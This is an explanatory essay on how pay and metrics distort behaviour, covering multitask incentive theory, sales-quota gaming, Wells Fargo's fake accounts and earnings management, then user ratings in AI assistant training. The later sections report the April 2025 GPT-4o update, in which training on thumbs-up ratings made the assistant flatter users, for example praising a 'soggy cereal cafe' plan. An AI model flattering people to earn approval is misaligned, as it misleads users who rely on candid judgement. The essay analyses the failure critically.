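Teams care about the half-year review because raises, bonuses and promotions depend on it. The managers who set their targets have their own targets to meet, and the executives of a listed company answer to investors who see new figures every quarter. Economists have studied these pressures mainly among salespeople and finance chiefs, whose results are easy to count. Very little of the research covers product teams, but it shows fairly well how people behave when their pay depends on a number.

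### Why a weak bonus can be best

Supporters of paying teachers by their students' test scores expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and good writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that the critics could be right even if the tests are accurate, because a bonus also changes how people divide their attention between tasks.

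Suppose an engineer divides her time between features that attract clicks, which her employer can measure, and careful work on quality, which it can't. On a fixed salary she does some of both because she likes the job. Then the company offers her a bonus of *a* for each extra hour's worth of feature work, judged by clicks. If she adds *x* hours of feature work and changes her quality work by *y* hours, the cost to her is

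½*x*² + ½*y*² + ½*xy*.

The last term makes an hour of one task more tiring when she does more of the other. Her best response is to add 4*a*/3 hours of feature work and cut 2*a*/3 hours of quality work. An hour of feature work is worth 10 to the company. The last two columns show the total gain, after subtracting her cost, for two possible values of an hour of quality work.

| Bonus (*a*) | Feature work | Quality work | Gain if quality work is worth 8 an hour | Gain if it is worth 20 an hour |
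|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +4 hours | −2 hours | +18 | −6 |
| 6 | +8 hours | −4 hours | +24 | −24 |
| 9 | +12 hours | −6 hours | +18 | −54 |

If quality work is worth 8 an hour, the best bonus is 6, well below the 10 that an hour of feature work brings in. If it is worth 20, every bonus makes things worse, although the clicks are valuable and the company measures them perfectly. The rule in this example is

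best bonus = 10 − ½ × (value of an hour of quality work),

because each extra hour of feature work displaces half an hour of quality work.

A noisy metric lowers the best bonus further, because it makes the engineer's pay depend partly on luck and she will want extra money for taking that risk. With the costs above, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula divides the bonus by 1 + ¾*r*σ², where *r* is how much she dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. If *r*σ² is 4/3, the best bonus falls from 6 to 3.

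In a more extreme case, the worker can switch effort freely between tasks and the unmeasured one is essential. A homeowner could offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, but then the builder has no reason to put effort into courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee is best here, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. They think this explains why home remodeling contracts seldom reward punctuality while commercial building contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify the quality they want and check it.

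This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that people will do some unmeasured work without extra pay. If the engineer already ignored quality on a fixed salary, a bonus for clicks couldn't make her spend less time on it. The second is that the tasks compete for her time. If building features also led her to find and fix faults, paying for features would improve quality too, and the company should pay a larger bonus.

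Ownership also changes the result. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit reward for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant bears the loss in its value, unlike a hired manager, so a strong reward for today's sales is less dangerous for a franchised restaurant.

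### A drug company changes its pay plan

Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) persuaded a large pharmaceutical company in an emerging economy to change how it paid its salespeople, and studied 458 sales territories over the 18 months before the change and the 18 months after. The salespeople mainly visited pharmacies, which led quickly to orders, and doctors, to tell them about the company's drugs. Doctor visits had no detectable effect on that month's sales, but the company believed they built loyalty.

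Under the old plan, salespeople got a lump-sum bonus if their territory reached its quarterly quota. From October 2008, they earned a commission on every sale above a somewhat lower quota. The researchers set the new quota so that a group that just reached the old quota would earn the same as before.

| Visits per day | Bonus plan | Commission plan |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies | 4.92 | 6.74 |
| Doctors | 10.08 | 7.93 |
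| Doctors, once the group had reached its quota | 12.98 | 6.86 |

Sales per person rose by about 24%. Doctor visits fell by about a fifth, to an average close to 7.5 a day, the level below which the company imposed a penalty. Under the bonus plan, salespeople who had reached their quota gained nothing by selling more that quarter, so they visited doctors. On commission, they still earned money from each extra sale, so they kept visiting pharmacies.

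All the territories switched at once, so there was no control group. Kishore and colleagues adjusted for the month and for differences between territories, but something else that changed in late 2008 could explain part of the rise in sales. The salespeople also reported their own visits, although managers made random checks. The shift in attention is still hard to explain without the switch, particularly since it reversed direction among people who had reached their quota.

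There is no sign that the company lost money by neglecting doctors. The losses would have to be very large to outweigh a 24% increase in sales, though 18 months may be too short to find out. The study is good evidence that pay redirects effort, but it provides little evidence that this hurts the firm.

### Sales that move to fit a deadline

Quotas also affect when people sell. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers sell more near the end of their fiscal year and less just after a new one begins, even after accounting for ordinary seasonal patterns. This is consistent with salespeople and executives working toward an annual target, but the year-end rise could come from harder work, from orders that customers would otherwise have placed a month later, or both.

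The cost is clearer in business software, where a salesperson's commission rate often rises with their total sales for the quarter. In an example from *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019), the rate is 2% for someone who sells $100,000, 5% at $500,000, 8% at $1 million and as much as 25% at $8 million.

Suppose a salesperson has two customers who would each pay $600,000, one in March and one in April, which fall in different quarters. She would earn a 5% commission on each deal, or $60,000 in all. If she gives the April customer 10% off to sign in March, her sales for that quarter total $1.14 million, and she earns 8% on all of it, about $91,000. The company has the same two customers but collects $60,000 less from them and pays about $31,000 more in commission.

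Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a leading software vendor agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal, which cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. The data covered close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, according to Kwak (2014) in *The Cost of Comp Plans*. For each deal, Larkin worked out what the salesperson would have earned if the deal had closed a quarter earlier or later, and estimated the extra discount associated with closing in the quarter that paid the salesperson more.

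This is one of the few estimates of what gaming a target costs a firm, but it leaves out any benefits of the pay plan. Kwak, who used to work in the industry, suggests that steep commissions may make people work hard enough to offset the cost of the discounts. They may also attract overconfident salespeople, who work hard for top rates they are unlikely to reach. He guesses that companies keep these plans partly because experienced salespeople would see any new plan as a pay cut.

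A reader with 25 years in the business thought Kwak's article blamed the wrong people. Salespeople can rarely give a 30% discount without approval, so the reader blamed most of the discounting on executives chasing quarterly numbers. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) gives some evidence that managers also game their own incentives. In data from 244 firms, sales managers close to their own quota had a personal reason to keep poor performers and lower those workers' quotas. Benson estimates that this incentive explains 13% to 15% of the decisions to retain poor performers or adjust their quotas.

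Even the timing of a bonus can affect sales. Pierce, in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, describes a randomized experiment at 294 car dealerships. Some dealerships received their sales bonus in advance and had to return it if they missed the target, while the amounts at stake stayed the same. Prepayment lowered sales by an estimated 5%, or $45 million over four months, and Pierce attributes this partly to stronger incentives for gaming. Behavioral economists had predicted an increase, so a company should probably not be too confident about how people will respond to a new scheme.

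### Short stays and the fear of a failed test

In January 2024, the median American employee had been with their employer for 3.9 years, and the median for those aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Someone who expects to leave soon has less reason to care about slow effects. Suppose a product change earns the company $1 million in its first year and loses $500,000 in each of the next four. The company loses $1 million overall, but at the end of the second year, when a manager might leave, the change still shows a net gain of $500,000. Promotion to another product can have the same effect, since the successor inherits the losses.

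Short tenure isn't always harmful, because a manager who plans to move on still needs a good reputation, and former colleagues may remember who launched a feature they had to remove. But reputation depends on what other people can see. A manager can easily describe a launch with a measured gain in a job interview, and it is hard for anyone to trace a slow decline back to the one launch, among hundreds, that started it.

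Career worries can also distort experiments. *Hyperopic Search* presents a mathematical model of a company that uses early experiments to judge both an idea and the manager who proposed it. In the model, managers who fear that a bad result will get them replaced design experiments that are likely to succeed, which makes the results much less informative.

Suppose half of a manager's ideas are good. In a fair test, a good idea passes 80% of the time and a bad one 20%, so half of all ideas pass and 80% of those are good. The manager then makes the test easier, perhaps by running it on the most loyal users or choosing a metric that almost any notification would raise. Now good ideas pass 95% of the time and bad ones 75%. The manager's success rate rises from 50% to 85%, but only 56% of the ideas that pass are good, barely more than the 50% expected without any test.

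Every test in this example could be properly randomized, with no early stopping and no false numbers. Statistical corrections for lucky wins wouldn't help much, because the easier test may measure its own metric accurately.

### When managers mistake the metric for the strategy

Salespeople who discount a deal to hit their quota know roughly what they are doing, but other people chase a metric because they have stopped noticing that it differs from the goal. For example, a manager whose job is to make customers happier may come to think of a survey score as satisfaction itself. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this surrogation.

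Their psychological explanation is that people faced with a hard question, such as whether customers are getting what they need, often answer an easier one, such as whether the score went up, without realizing they have changed the question. In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that people were most prone to this when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy, and less prone when it depended on several.

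People still tended to confuse a strategy with its measures after the researchers removed the incentive, and even when acting on that confusion cost them money, so greed alone doesn't explain the results. In a follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, people who had helped select the strategy were less likely to do this. Discussing the strategy without choosing it didn't seem to have the same effect.

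Experiments can isolate this mistake, but they can't show how common it is among managers who have worked with a product for years. Experience might make these managers more aware of the metric's faults, or years of looking at the same dashboard might make them forget those faults. If surrogation is common, changing the bonus won't be enough, because a manager who believes that more clicks mean happier readers will keep defending clickbait after the company stops tying bonuses to clicks.

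### Wells Fargo's eight products

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, wanted lasting relationships with its customers. It measured these by cross-selling, the number of its products each household had, and set a goal of eight under the slogan "Eight is great". Branch employees had demanding sales quotas and could lose their jobs if they missed them. Many met their quotas by opening accounts and ordering credit cards for customers who hadn't asked for them.

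By September 2016, when regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed penalties of $185 million, the bank had fired about 5,300 people over these practices. It later estimated that employees might have opened as many as 3.5 million unauthorized accounts. Most of these accounts earned the bank almost nothing, and its first round of fee refunds came to about $2.6 million. In 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, and it lifted the limit in June 2025. The bank also paid $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

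Michael Harris and Tayler, who helped name surrogation, later used the bank as an example of it. Surrogation seems to describe the executives better than the branch employees. An employee who forges a signature can't believe that the new account represents a lasting relationship, and fear of dismissal is enough to explain the forgery. Executives who saw the number of accounts rise could have mistaken it in good faith for proof of loyal customers, at least until the warnings piled up.

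Wells Fargo's executives also had their own reason to want the cross-selling figures to keep rising, because the bank reported them to investors as evidence that its strategy was working. $500 million of the 2020 settlement was for misleading investors.

This is a clear case of over-optimization, because the fake accounts cost the bank far more than they earned. But regulators and prosecutors imposed most of the documented costs. If nobody outside the bank had acted, the customers would still have suffered, and the bank might have carried on for years.

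### Inflated earnings that fool nobody

Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that executives may damage their companies to report better numbers even when investors see through it completely and value the shares accordingly.

In a simplified version of the model, a company has true earnings of 100, and investors value it at ten times what they believe its true earnings to be. The manager can raise reported earnings by *b*, for example by giving up a good investment, but this lowers the company's true value by *b*². She cares equally about today's market value and the true value, perhaps because she will sell some of her shares soon.

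Each extra unit of reported earnings adds 10 to the firm's market value, whatever investors expect. Once the manager has inflated earnings by *b* units, the next unit lowers the firm's true value by 2*b*, so she stops at *b* = 5, where the gain equals the loss. Investors can do the same calculation, so they subtract 5 from the earnings she reports and take another 25 off the firm's value for the damage.

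| What the manager does | What investors expect | Market value today | True value | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | Honesty | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inflates by 5 | Honesty | 1,050 | 975 | 1,012.5 |
| Reports honestly | Inflation of 5 | 925 | 1,000 | 962.5 |
| Inflates by 5 | Inflation of 5 | 975 | 975 | 975 |

The manager does better by inflating in either case. The company ends up in the last row, where investors value it correctly and everyone is worse off than in the first row. If she reported honestly, investors would think she had inflated a weak result, because they can't see what she did. So accurate share prices don't show that management is farsighted.

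The damage depends heavily on how much the manager cares about today's share price. If she gave it a weight of one fifth instead of one half, she would inflate earnings by only 1.25 and destroy about 1.6 of value instead of 25. This is the usual argument for making executives wait longer before they can sell their shares.

### What finance chiefs admit

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. About 78% said they would give up economic value for smooth earnings. Four-fifths said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and just over half said they would delay a new project even if this meant a small loss of value.

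The researchers were surprised that the executives preferred these real sacrifices to accounting adjustments that the rules allowed, according to Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*. But the survey took place in late 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when an unusual accounting choice could have attracted a lot of suspicion, unlike canceling an advertising campaign.

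It isn't entirely clear whether the 78% of executives were saying what they would do or what they actually do. The 2004 version of the paper describes what they would do, whereas the published version (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) describes them as admitting to it. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) goes further and claims that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroy more value than the high-profile frauds of the time did, which is a lot to conclude from a survey of attitudes.

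Some of these sacrifices may also be sensible. The executives thought the market reacted severely when a company missed its target. If delaying a project costs the company $1 million, but missing the target would make it harder to raise money or keep customers, the delay could still be good for shareholders.

The same researchers later surveyed 169 chief financial officers of public companies for *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2012). The officers estimated that in any given period about a fifth of firms manage their earnings to misrepresent their performance, typically by around 10% of earnings per share. They were describing other companies as well as their own, so they had less reason to be discreet but were also partly guessing. Their estimate doesn't contradict the 78% because it covers only misleading reports, not every sacrifice made to meet a target.

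### Do companies really invest less?

In work published in 2023, Stephen Terry used company accounts to compare firms that just met analysts' profit forecasts with firms that just missed them. The two groups should be similar, but those that just met the forecast had increased their research spending less. Managers who just missed it were paid less, which gave managers a reason to hold down spending to meet the forecast.

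Terry then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that this pressure slows growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers social welfare by about 1%. After 30 years, the slower growth would leave incomes about 1.5% lower. These estimates depend on the model, in which the pressure also does some good because profit targets restrain managers who would otherwise overspend on projects that benefit themselves.

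In a 2017 study, Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen looked at chief executives whose shares and options were about to vest, meaning they could soon sell them. Companies usually set vesting dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to reflect a particular quarter's investment opportunities. In quarters when more of the chief executive's equity vested, growth in research and capital spending was lower, and companies gave more positive earnings guidance.

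Lower investment could be a good decision if the projects were bad. In a second study, in 2022, Edmans, Fang and Allen Huang found that companies were also more likely to buy back shares or announce acquisitions when more equity was vesting, and that shareholder returns over the next few years were worse. Chief executives tended to sell their own shares soon after the company had bought some, which would be strange if they thought the shares were cheap. But the vesting dates weren't randomly assigned, and boards might sometimes choose them with future projects in mind.

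Another sign of impatience is that many companies demand a higher return from new projects than their investors seem to require. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites this as support for the view that firms pass up profitable investments. If investors require 8% and a company rejects everything below 12%, it will turn down a project that earns 10%. However, managers may be correcting for the optimism of people who propose projects, which seems a reasonable precaution because the winner's curse inflates measured gains.

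### The case against widespread short-termism

Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, pointed out in 2018 that critics had been accusing American companies of short-termism for decades. If the critics had been right, the lack of investment should have reduced profits by then, but profits stayed high relative to the size of the economy. Investors also paid high prices for young companies with no profits, which impatient investors wouldn't be expected to do.

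Mark Roe of Harvard Law School makes a related argument using national figures. Research spending in the United States rose during the period when pressure from the stock market was supposedly reducing it. Capital spending did weaken, but it also weakened in other rich countries, including some where the stock market has less influence over companies.

Short holding periods aren't a problem in themselves. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader can profit from a new factory before it pays off. If other investors recognize that the factory is worthwhile, the share price rises at once, and even someone who sells the next day gains. Fast trading does harm only if something interferes with this process, such as share price swings that are unrelated to the business and make it more expensive to raise money.

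These arguments make it hard to believe that short-termism is ruining the economy, but they are much weaker against the smaller effects that Terry and Edmans found. A loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year would be too small to see in national figures, and total research spending can rise even while thousands of companies each cut theirs slightly to meet a forecast. Kaplan and Roe are probably right about the overall scale, but earnings targets probably do distort some decisions, as the studies of individual companies found.

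Private companies don't face a daily share price, so comparing them with public ones should help show the effect of investor pressure. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared similar American companies of both kinds in 2015. The public ones invested less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. That difference between industries fits Stein's model, in which inflating earnings is worthwhile because investors use them to judge the future.

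But Naomi Feldman and colleagues found in 2021, using US corporate tax returns, that public companies invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research. Companies also shifted investment toward research after going public and away from it after going private. The two studies used different samples, and Asker and colleagues measured investment mainly in fixed assets. Public companies could therefore be too cautious about investing in buildings and machines while still spending more than private ones on research.

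Research spending may be a poor guide to how patient a company is. In another 2015 study, Shai Bernstein compared companies that went public with companies that filed to but then withdrew, using swings in the stock market to separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies. After listing, companies' own inventions declined in quality and skilled inventors left, though the companies bought more inventions from outside. Overall, the evidence doesn't support a simple rule that private ownership makes companies more patient.

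### From salespeople and executives to product teams

High valuations of unprofitable companies are good evidence that investors can wait for profits, but in the meantime they still need some other way to judge a company. For an online service, this is often the number of users. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat the choice between growth and profit margins as a multitask problem, in which a company's emphasis depends partly on what the stock market rewards at the time. A company can therefore be willing to wait a long time for profit while pushing hard for immediate growth.

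In February 2022, Meta reported the first quarterly fall in Facebook's daily users. Its shares fell 26% the next day, cutting its market value by more than $230 billion. The user count explains only part of the drop, because Meta also forecast weak revenue and warned about the effect of Apple's privacy rules. Even so, any executive who saw the drop would have a strong reason to care about the next quarter's daily users.

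Financial pressure on an executive has to pass through several steps before it leads to a particular notification. The executive has to turn the pressure into a company goal, managers have to divide the goal among teams, and a team has to find that notifications are the quickest way to reach it. Google's emergency over search revenue in 2019 is a documented example of pressure passing through some of these steps, though the head of search resisted. None of the studies of earnings targets or vesting dates traced the effects to a product launch.

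The evidence on employees is closer to a product team's situation, but product teams are paid differently. Most product managers and engineers earn a salary, an annual bonus and often shares, rather than a percentage of the clicks they bring in, so the multitask model would predict that they feel a weaker pull toward the metric than a software salesperson does. A promotion, though, is all or nothing, much like the drug company's old bonus, so the pull could be strong for someone just short of the next level.

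If product teams behaved like those salespeople, a team slightly below its target in June would rush out any change that might raise the metric before the review. A team that had already met its target would save its next good idea for July. The rushed changes should also do worse in long-run comparisons. Companies could check this in their own records of launch dates, targets and, sometimes, holdouts.

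## How user ratings and return visits steer AI assistants

Product teams for AI assistants such as ChatGPT also watch ratings and return visits. An assistant's answers come from a large language model, a program that learned to write by processing huge amounts of text. During training, user ratings can serve as a reward signal, a score used to make the model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Later, when the company tests a new version on some of its users, their ratings and return visits can help it decide whether to launch that version.

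### Ratings as a reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updates its models:

1. The company starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text.
2. It trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or by other models.
3. It gives the model a prompt, has it write responses and scores them with several reward signals.
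4. It adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. OpenAI has to decide how much weight to give each signal, much as a social network weights clicks and comments in its ranking formula.

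Suppose someone asks an assistant to judge a business plan that assumes every customer will come back weekly. A candid answer points out the flaw, while a flattering one praises the plan. The company scores both as

score = quality + *w* × predicted chance of a thumbs-up,

where *w* is the weight on user ratings. The candid answer has a quality of 0.8 and a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. The flattering answer has a quality of only 0.5, but a 90% chance of a thumbs-up.

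In a standard simplified model of this kind of training,

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(*D*/β).

Here *D* is the flattering answer's score minus the candid one's, and β sets how close the model must stay to its earlier behavior. Suppose β is 0.05 and the model flattered people 20% of the time before training, or odds of 1 to 4.

| Weight on ratings (*w*) | Score of candid answer | Score of flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
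|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 3% |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 65% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a fairly ordinary adjustment could give a company a very different assistant. User ratings do little harm at a weight of 0.5. At 0.75, the flattering answer scores slightly higher than the candid one, and training then amplifies that small difference.

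Training is a bigger change than reordering a feed because it changes what the model writes, including for people who have never rated an answer. A feed's formula chooses among posts that people have already written, although publishers may write differently in response. Someone who dislikes a clickbait post can scroll to the next one, but someone asking about a business plan usually gets a single answer and may not realize that a more critical one was possible.

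### Approval as a launch criterion

Before releasing a new version in early 2025, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as math and coding, along with safety tests that mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users cause direct harm. Expert staff also talked to the model at length to see whether anything felt wrong, which the company informally called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers, and how they used the product.

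User ratings were used both to train the model and to evaluate it in an A/B test. If people tend to rate flattering answers higher, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the A/B test then counts the flattery as an improvement. The test can detect that people dislike a new version, but it can't detect an error that their own ratings introduced in training.

Choosing among versions of an assistant by user ratings can make flattery worse. Suppose a company tests five versions that are equally useful but differ in how much they flatter people. The highest-rated version will tend to be the most flattering, even if all five were otherwise trained the same way and nobody at the company wanted a flattering assistant.

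### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which this seems to have happened. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because of its sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, for an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

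Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. According to OpenAI, the changes they tried included fresher data, better use of the assistant's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

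OpenAI narrowed the versions down to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told the Times that HH had felt off to the team. It praised people excessively and seemed to encourage them too strongly to keep chatting. OpenAI went with the favorable numbers despite the unease of some of its most experienced testers.

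OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users on Friday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential.

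By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How well the two accounts agree

OpenAI's account and the Times investigation largely agree, but some of the most interesting details come from sources the Times didn't name.

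| Claim | Who reports it |
|---|---|
| Training included a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | OpenAI |
| People in the A/B test liked the new version | OpenAI, and four unnamed employees |
| They were also more likely to return daily | Four unnamed employees |
| Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off | OpenAI, and an unnamed member of Model Behavior |
| Model Behavior set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
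| Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | OpenAI |
| The company launched because of the favorable response from users | OpenAI |

The claims about the chat channel and the hands-on testing are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI's specialists had identified sycophancy before the launch, the company knowingly released a model with the problem. If they had only a vague sense that the tone was wrong, the company mostly failed to detect the problem. Both claims could be literally true, since a team can discuss a problem in a chat channel without raising it as a formal objection. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

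The employees' claim about daily returns also matters because OpenAI's explanation of the launch mentions only that users liked the model. Their version is plausible, since the company says it looks at usage patterns in A/B tests. But neither account includes the size of any effect, so we can't tell whether HH's numbers were slightly or much better.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it said that several changes may have contributed, and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal to test it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which staff found that training had put too much weight on the exchanges that users liked.

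Restoring the previous version, a late-March update known as GG, didn't fully solve the problem either. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG anyway because an older model would have lost recent gains in math, science and coding. A website can usually remove one bad button and keep its other new features, but a model update combines many changes in a single set of learned behavior, so OpenAI had no simple way to remove the flattery without losing those gains.

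### What the update shows about over-optimizing

A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer, so ratings are a useful metric. They became less reliable when OpenAI trained the model to earn good ones, as Goodhart's law would predict. The update also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about rewarding only what you can measure. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, so a version could earn higher ratings while becoming less candid, without any score falling. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic, which makes the rival assistant Claude, had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

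OpenAI faced a choice like that of the imaginary manager who could have rejected a fitness notification for being annoying. To stop the launch, someone would have had to delay a long-planned update because a few colleagues disliked its tone, even though the users who had tried it seemed happy. OpenAI later called its decision to launch a mistake and promised to let such objections block future launches.

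Testing each change separately also gave false reassurance. Suppose a model's main reward signal keeps flattery down, and the model starts to flatter people only when that signal has lost a third of its influence. If three changes each weaken the signal's influence by a fifth, each one passes its own test. Together they leave 0.8³, or about 51%, of that influence, and the model starts to flatter people. OpenAI's early assessment describes a similar effect, though without numbers.

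The evidence doesn't show that the update was another delayed reversal, like Google's excess ads or Facebook's clickbait. Complaints arrived within a day, and OpenAI withdrew HH before anyone could see whether people would tire of it. A two-month A/B test might well have favored HH even more strongly, which would have made the wrong decision look safer.

The general public may have reacted so differently from the people in the test because the test averaged over everyone, while a small number of heavy users noticed the flattery and posted about it. Or each compliment may have seemed pleasant on its own, and people only realized how indiscriminate the praise was when they compared screenshots. Complaints on social media come from an unrepresentative group, so most users may even have still been happy with HH when OpenAI withdrew it.

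The harm to OpenAI is uncertain. The update embarrassed the company, but ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 500 million that April to 800 million by November, and no published figure shows that HH lowered the firm's long-run value. The best evidence of harm is OpenAI's decision to give up HH despite its better ratings and more daily visits. Unless OpenAI acted purely out of concern for its users, it must have expected to lose something more important by keeping HH, such as people's trust.

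Neither account links the launch to anyone's bonus or promotion, or to investor demands. Those pressures may have been present, but the company could easily have made the mistake without them, because the update did well on several tests and poorly on only one, which was informal.

### The goal of 5% more daily users

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015, and its staff didn't always care how many people used its products. In early 2023, Turley hired an audience measurement company to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was. OpenAI then hired thousands of people, many of them from large technology companies that depend on keeping users' attention. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become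 an important measure.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to the company's internal chat told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the message said OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that users weren't connecting with the safer version of the chatbot. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

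ChatGPT grew from 500 million to 800 million weekly users in about seven months, or roughly 7% a month, so at that pace it could have reached the goal of a 5% increase in a few weeks. Weekly and daily users are different measures, but the comparison suggests that either growth had slowed sharply by October or the memo meant 5% on top of the growth OpenAI already expected. The second goal would have been demanding; by comparison, Pinterest's badges ended up adding only 2.5%.

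The deadline may have mattered more than the percentage. Staff had less than three months, which is short given how slowly ranking changes on social media affect daily users. A team working toward a year-end goal therefore has good reason to prefer changes that bring people back quickly. Giving an assistant a warmer personality could plausibly do that faster than reducing its factual errors, because people may take months to notice the improvement in accuracy.

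No public evidence connects the memo to a particular change in the model, though. In the same month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could make ChatGPT friendlier again, and the company let users choose among several personalities. The slowdown, the complaints about GPT-5, or both might have prompted this. Letting people choose is different from making everyone's assistant more flattering, but someone who picks a friendly personality may not realize that its advice could be less candid.

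On December 2, 2025, OpenAI issued a "code red" that redirected the whole company's resources, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026). OpenAI passed one billion active users in July 2026. As competition increased, it had missed an earlier target date reported by US media, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

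### Investors in late 2026

OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June 2026. That month, The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) reported a target valuation of up to $1 trillion and a possible September debut. As of early December, OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027. Anthropic went public first, raising a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

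*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes reports by several newspapers that rely largely on unnamed sources. According to these reports, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and around 20% below the company's expectations. OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and the valuation it wanted, and expected to burn through $45 billion this year. OpenAI replied that its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing rapidly.

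In Stein's model, managers sacrifice more of the future when they care more about today's valuation. OpenAI has strong reason to care about its valuation because it is trying to raise money and preparing to go public, so its incentive to produce good user and revenue figures in the next few quarters is probably stronger than it was in April 2025. But a source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would cover almost three years at this year's rate of spending, so the company doesn't have to chase every quick gain to survive.

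Anthropic is under less immediate financial strain. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's listing documents, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, although its growth slowed in the third quarter. But it now has a daily share price, which creates the kind of pressure that made finance chiefs cut research to meet a forecast.

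### What each way of charging rewards

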